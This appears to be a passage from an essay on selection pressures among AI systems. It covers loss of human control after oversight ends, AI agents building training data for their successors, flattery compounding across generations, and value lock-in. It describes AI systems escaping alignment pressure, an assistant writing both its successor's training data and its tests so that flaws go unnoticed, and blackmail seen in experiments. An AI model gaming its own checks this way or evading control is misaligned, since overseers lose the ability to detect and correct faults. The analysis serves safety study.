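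People can also lose influence over AI even if their population doesn't shrink. In a separate model by Lo and Zhao, staying able to manage without AI slows human population growth by 30%, but only people who have kept that ability reproduce when AI fails. The penalty people can impose on self-directed AI systems is proportional to how many people have stayed independent, up to a maximum of 0.5. In their example, alignment slows AI systems' growth by 20%, so the penalty has to exceed 0.2 for aligned systems to outgrow self-directed ones.

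More reliable AI leaves people less able to control it. With 50 AI generations in a human one, if AI fails in 1% of them, selection favours full independence and people can impose the maximum penalty. If AI fails in only 0.2% of them, selection favours an independent share of about 32%, and the penalty falls to 0.16, which is too weak.

Something similar could happen to candour much sooner. Raters who let an AI system check every business plan might stop checking the rent themselves, and would then be worse at noticing when an assistant ignored it. This is an inference. Raters can also relearn how to check the figures far faster than a population can evolve.

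### After control ends

So far, people have influenced AI systems by choosing which ones to help, and they currently also control them directly by deciding which ones to run and copy. Lo and Zhao ask what would happen to an aligned population of AI systems if that direct control ended.

They prove that control determines the mixture of systems present when control ends, but not what selection favours afterwards. If the type that grows fastest under the new conditions is present, the population eventually approaches that type, however aligned the population was at first. If selection favours systems with no alignment, the least aligned type still present takes over. Removing every self-directed system would therefore help only until retraining produced another one.

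Suppose that people give no rewards and help all systems equally, and that alignment slows growth by 5%. If failures are rare, the number of fully aligned systems relative to fully self-directed ones changes over 50 AI generations by a factor of about:

0.95^50 ≈ 0.077

If each AI generation lasts six months, fifty of them take about as long as one human generation. But a 92% fall in the ratio doesn't always mean a visible loss of alignment. The next table applies the same 5% disadvantage to a population of only these two types.

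| Self-directed share when control ends | Aligned share after 50 AI generations | AI generations until aligned systems are a minority |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | Almost none |
| 1% | 88% | 90 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 180 |
| One in a million | More than 99.99% | 270 |

Selection is equally strong in every row. A regulator who checked the last row's population after 25 years would find almost perfect alignment and might conclude that it no longer needed support.

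Lo and Zhao simulated the same transition and found a similar delay. They first put a population through 40 generations of penalties and rewards, then removed both. With 50 AI generations per human generation, the aligned share averaged at least 87% over the first human generation in all three cases. In the long run, the shares would be 48%, 38% and 20%. The last is below the one-third share that people needed in that example, but the population would have looked safe for decades before falling that low.

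The decline was slow for two reasons. The earlier penalties had made the less aligned types very rare, as in the lower rows of the table. People also kept directing help to aligned systems after failures, so selection favoured a mixture, not complete self-direction. In a similar example, where alignment reduces growth by 10% and a failure occurs every 20 generations on average, the best mixture is half aligned and outgrows a fully aligned lineage by only 1.7% per generation. If people helped all systems equally, a fully self-directed lineage would outgrow the fully aligned one by about 10%.

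The decline is slow, just as the worked soil kept favouring the same gene for generations after the worms stopped working it. This gives people time to restore the old conditions, but only if they measure both which systems are spreading and how aligned the average system is.

Waiting also makes recovery slower. If aligned systems lost ground at 5% per generation for 50 generations and better policy then gave them a 1% advantage per generation, they would need about 258 generations to regain their former position. Lo and Zhao therefore want accurate ways to reward aligned systems in place before control ends.

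### AI systems that build for their successors

Baciak and colleagues call coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) "niche constructors" because these agents change the software in which they and later systems work. Their best example is the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's project to reproduce an older language model cheaply. AI agents made 110 improvements to its training code in 12 hours without human help.

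Those improvements made training more efficient, but they don't show that the agents changed which values training favoured. Baciak and colleagues argue for such an effect by analogy and don't measure it. They also say that AI doesn't yet redesign itself in a closed loop.

Better evidence comes from inside the companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase, up from low single digits in February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. It also says that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that reaching that point isn't inevitable. But ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026)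 reports that leading labs think that point is near.

Most of this code probably has little effect on whether an assistant is candid. Training data and scoring matter more, and AI systems already help with both. Claude wrote and rewrote the advice conversations that nearly eliminated blackmail in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments. Chen and colleagues' AI agents designed whole training methods to correct known faults. These were research projects with human supervision, so they show that AI systems can build this part of their environment, but not how much of it they build for released models.

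If an assistant helps to train its successor, its faults may shrink or grow from one generation to the next. Let d be the amount by which an assistant flatters people too much, in percentage points. Suppose it passes on g times that amount through the examples and scores it produces, and each round of training adds a new error, e. If people supply a share h of the examples and scores, without any bias towards flattery, the successor's excess is:

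d(next) = g(1 − h)d + e

With invented values of g = 1.2 and e = 1, each assistant would flatter 20% more than its predecessor if people supplied nothing.

| Share supplied by people (h) | Excess flattery in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0% | Keeps growing |
| 10% | Keeps growing |
| 20% | 25 points |
| 50% | 2.5 points |

Excess flattery keeps growing from one assistant to the next if the human share is below about 17%, and levels off if the share is higher. If each assistant instead corrected a fifth of the flattery it inherited, g would be 0.8 and the excess would settle at 5 points even with no human contribution.

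A developer can affect whether g is above or below 1. In the advice experiment, the assistant improved on its own faults when it compared each answer with a written constitution. A model that judges answers by its own preferences is more likely to pass them on. It also matters whether the same model writes both the training examples and the tests. An assistant that doesn't count praise for the bakery as a fault might fill the training conversations with it, then write a test that doesn't mention rent. The successor would pass, and the developer would see no sign of a problem.

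Competition over speed puts another pressure on this loop. If careful checks make each generation take a tenth longer, a rival that skips them can train eleven models in the time a careful developer trains ten. An AI system that designed its own successors would face the same choice between speed and checking. A lineage with no checks might soon lose whatever had made it successful. Competition would therefore probably favour some care about passing on values, but less than the people who hold those values would want.

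### Values stored as files

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give reasons to expect much greater stability in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, would make it possible to store complex values digitally, and that an institution could then preserve them very accurately for a very long time. They expect only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action to interrupt this.

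The argument relies on error correction. An institution could keep three copies of an assistant's weights in different places and compare them every night. Where the copies differ on a digit, it would keep the version that two of them share. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a particular binary digit wrong between comparisons, the chance that at least two are wrong, and so the majority is wrong, is about three in a trillion. More copies would reduce that chance further, and the distance between them protects against fires and floods.

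An AI assistant's weights can stay exactly the same for as long as somebody maintains the storage, so a candid assistant could still give the same advice about a bakery in a thousand years, if anyone still ran the assistant. Living things can't stay fixed in this way. A worm, for example, inherits its genes with occasional mutations, and its soil changes with the weather.

That condition is the main weakness in applying the argument to competing AI systems. Exact copying removes the transmission term of the Price equation, which covers values lost in retraining, but leaves the selection term unchanged. If flattering assistants keep attracting more users, candid ones will become rarer even if both kinds copy themselves perfectly.

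A factory that uses bacteria to make mevalonic acid grows them from a frozen sample, so it can start again after non-producers take over. Storing an AI assistant is somewhat similar, but developers have an advantage because the assistant's weights don't mutate while people use it. The risk comes when the developer replaces the assistant with a more capable one, which can't be an exact copy.

A stored assistant could help with that step by judging its successors. It would apply the same standards however many models it judged, and a rival couldn't gradually persuade it that flattery was kindness. But new models could learn what it overlooks, and its training wouldn't cover laws or kinds of business that appeared later. Someone would have to update it, and each update could change its values.

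Error correction also works only when errors are independent. If an attacker, an employee or an AI agent with the right permissions changes all three copies in the same way, the nightly comparison finds no disagreement. Finnveden and colleagues account for this with an exception for deliberate action. But in a competitive industry, an AI system's values usually change through deliberate action, because developers retrain their models.

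Lock-in is therefore most plausible where one institution, or several acting together, can also stop others from spreading rival systems. Competition between lineages would then largely end, and exact copying could preserve the values of the remaining systems. Teams and AI systems inside the institution would still compete for budgets and influence, and the institution might fall behind any rival it failed to control.

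### Can competition be postponed?

Some people expect competition to have little effect on the final values of very capable AI systems. A system that cared about something other than growth could imitate its most ruthless rivals at first, gather resources, and later spend them on what it cared about.

This plan works badly for candour, because advice is useful only when someone needs it. Like Chassang's pragmatic farms, an assistant that waited until it had won the market would help nobody in the meantime. The value would also have to survive many generations without affecting the system's behaviour, and retraining could remove it during that time without anyone noticing.

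However, continued competition doesn't have to destroy every value people care about. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025) argues that human values came from competition for scarce resources. Old traits can also last a very long time under strong selection if their surroundings still suit them, as the earthworm's freshwater kidneys have. But the competition that produced human values took place among people who needed one another. Honesty may have helped people because their neighbours remembered lies, but an AI assistant that praises a bad business plan may never meet the user again.

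### The danger of keeping a mistake

A value that lasts for centuries is good only if it was the right value. People commenting on *decoupling deliberation from competition*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, guessed how much of the future's potential value humanity might lose through poor reasoning, including by asking AI systems to lock in mistaken beliefs. One thought it was easily more than half. Another guessed 10% from mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid and a further 10% from mistakes that are harder to avoid, and thought competition might prevent perhaps half of the first kind. No data supports these guesses, but the second commenter has a point, because competition can expose bad ideas as well as wear away good values.

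Developers have already used standards they would regret keeping. For example, one scoring model did badly when Kutasov and colleagues used it to select training examples. A company that had made it the permanent judge would have preserved its faults.

Nuanced values are especially easy to lock in wrongly because so much of their content depends on circumstances. A rule about respecting a user's choice might suit an adult with a business plan but not someone in the middle of a delusion, and the people who write it won't think of every case. For a value like candour, it may be wiser to lock in a way of correcting the standard than the current standard itself. An institution could keep exact copies of old models, tests and ratings, and prevent any one person or AI system from secretly changing them, while still letting people revise the standard in public. People could compare a new assistant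 with the old copies to see how far it had moved, but they would still have to decide whether the change was an improvement.
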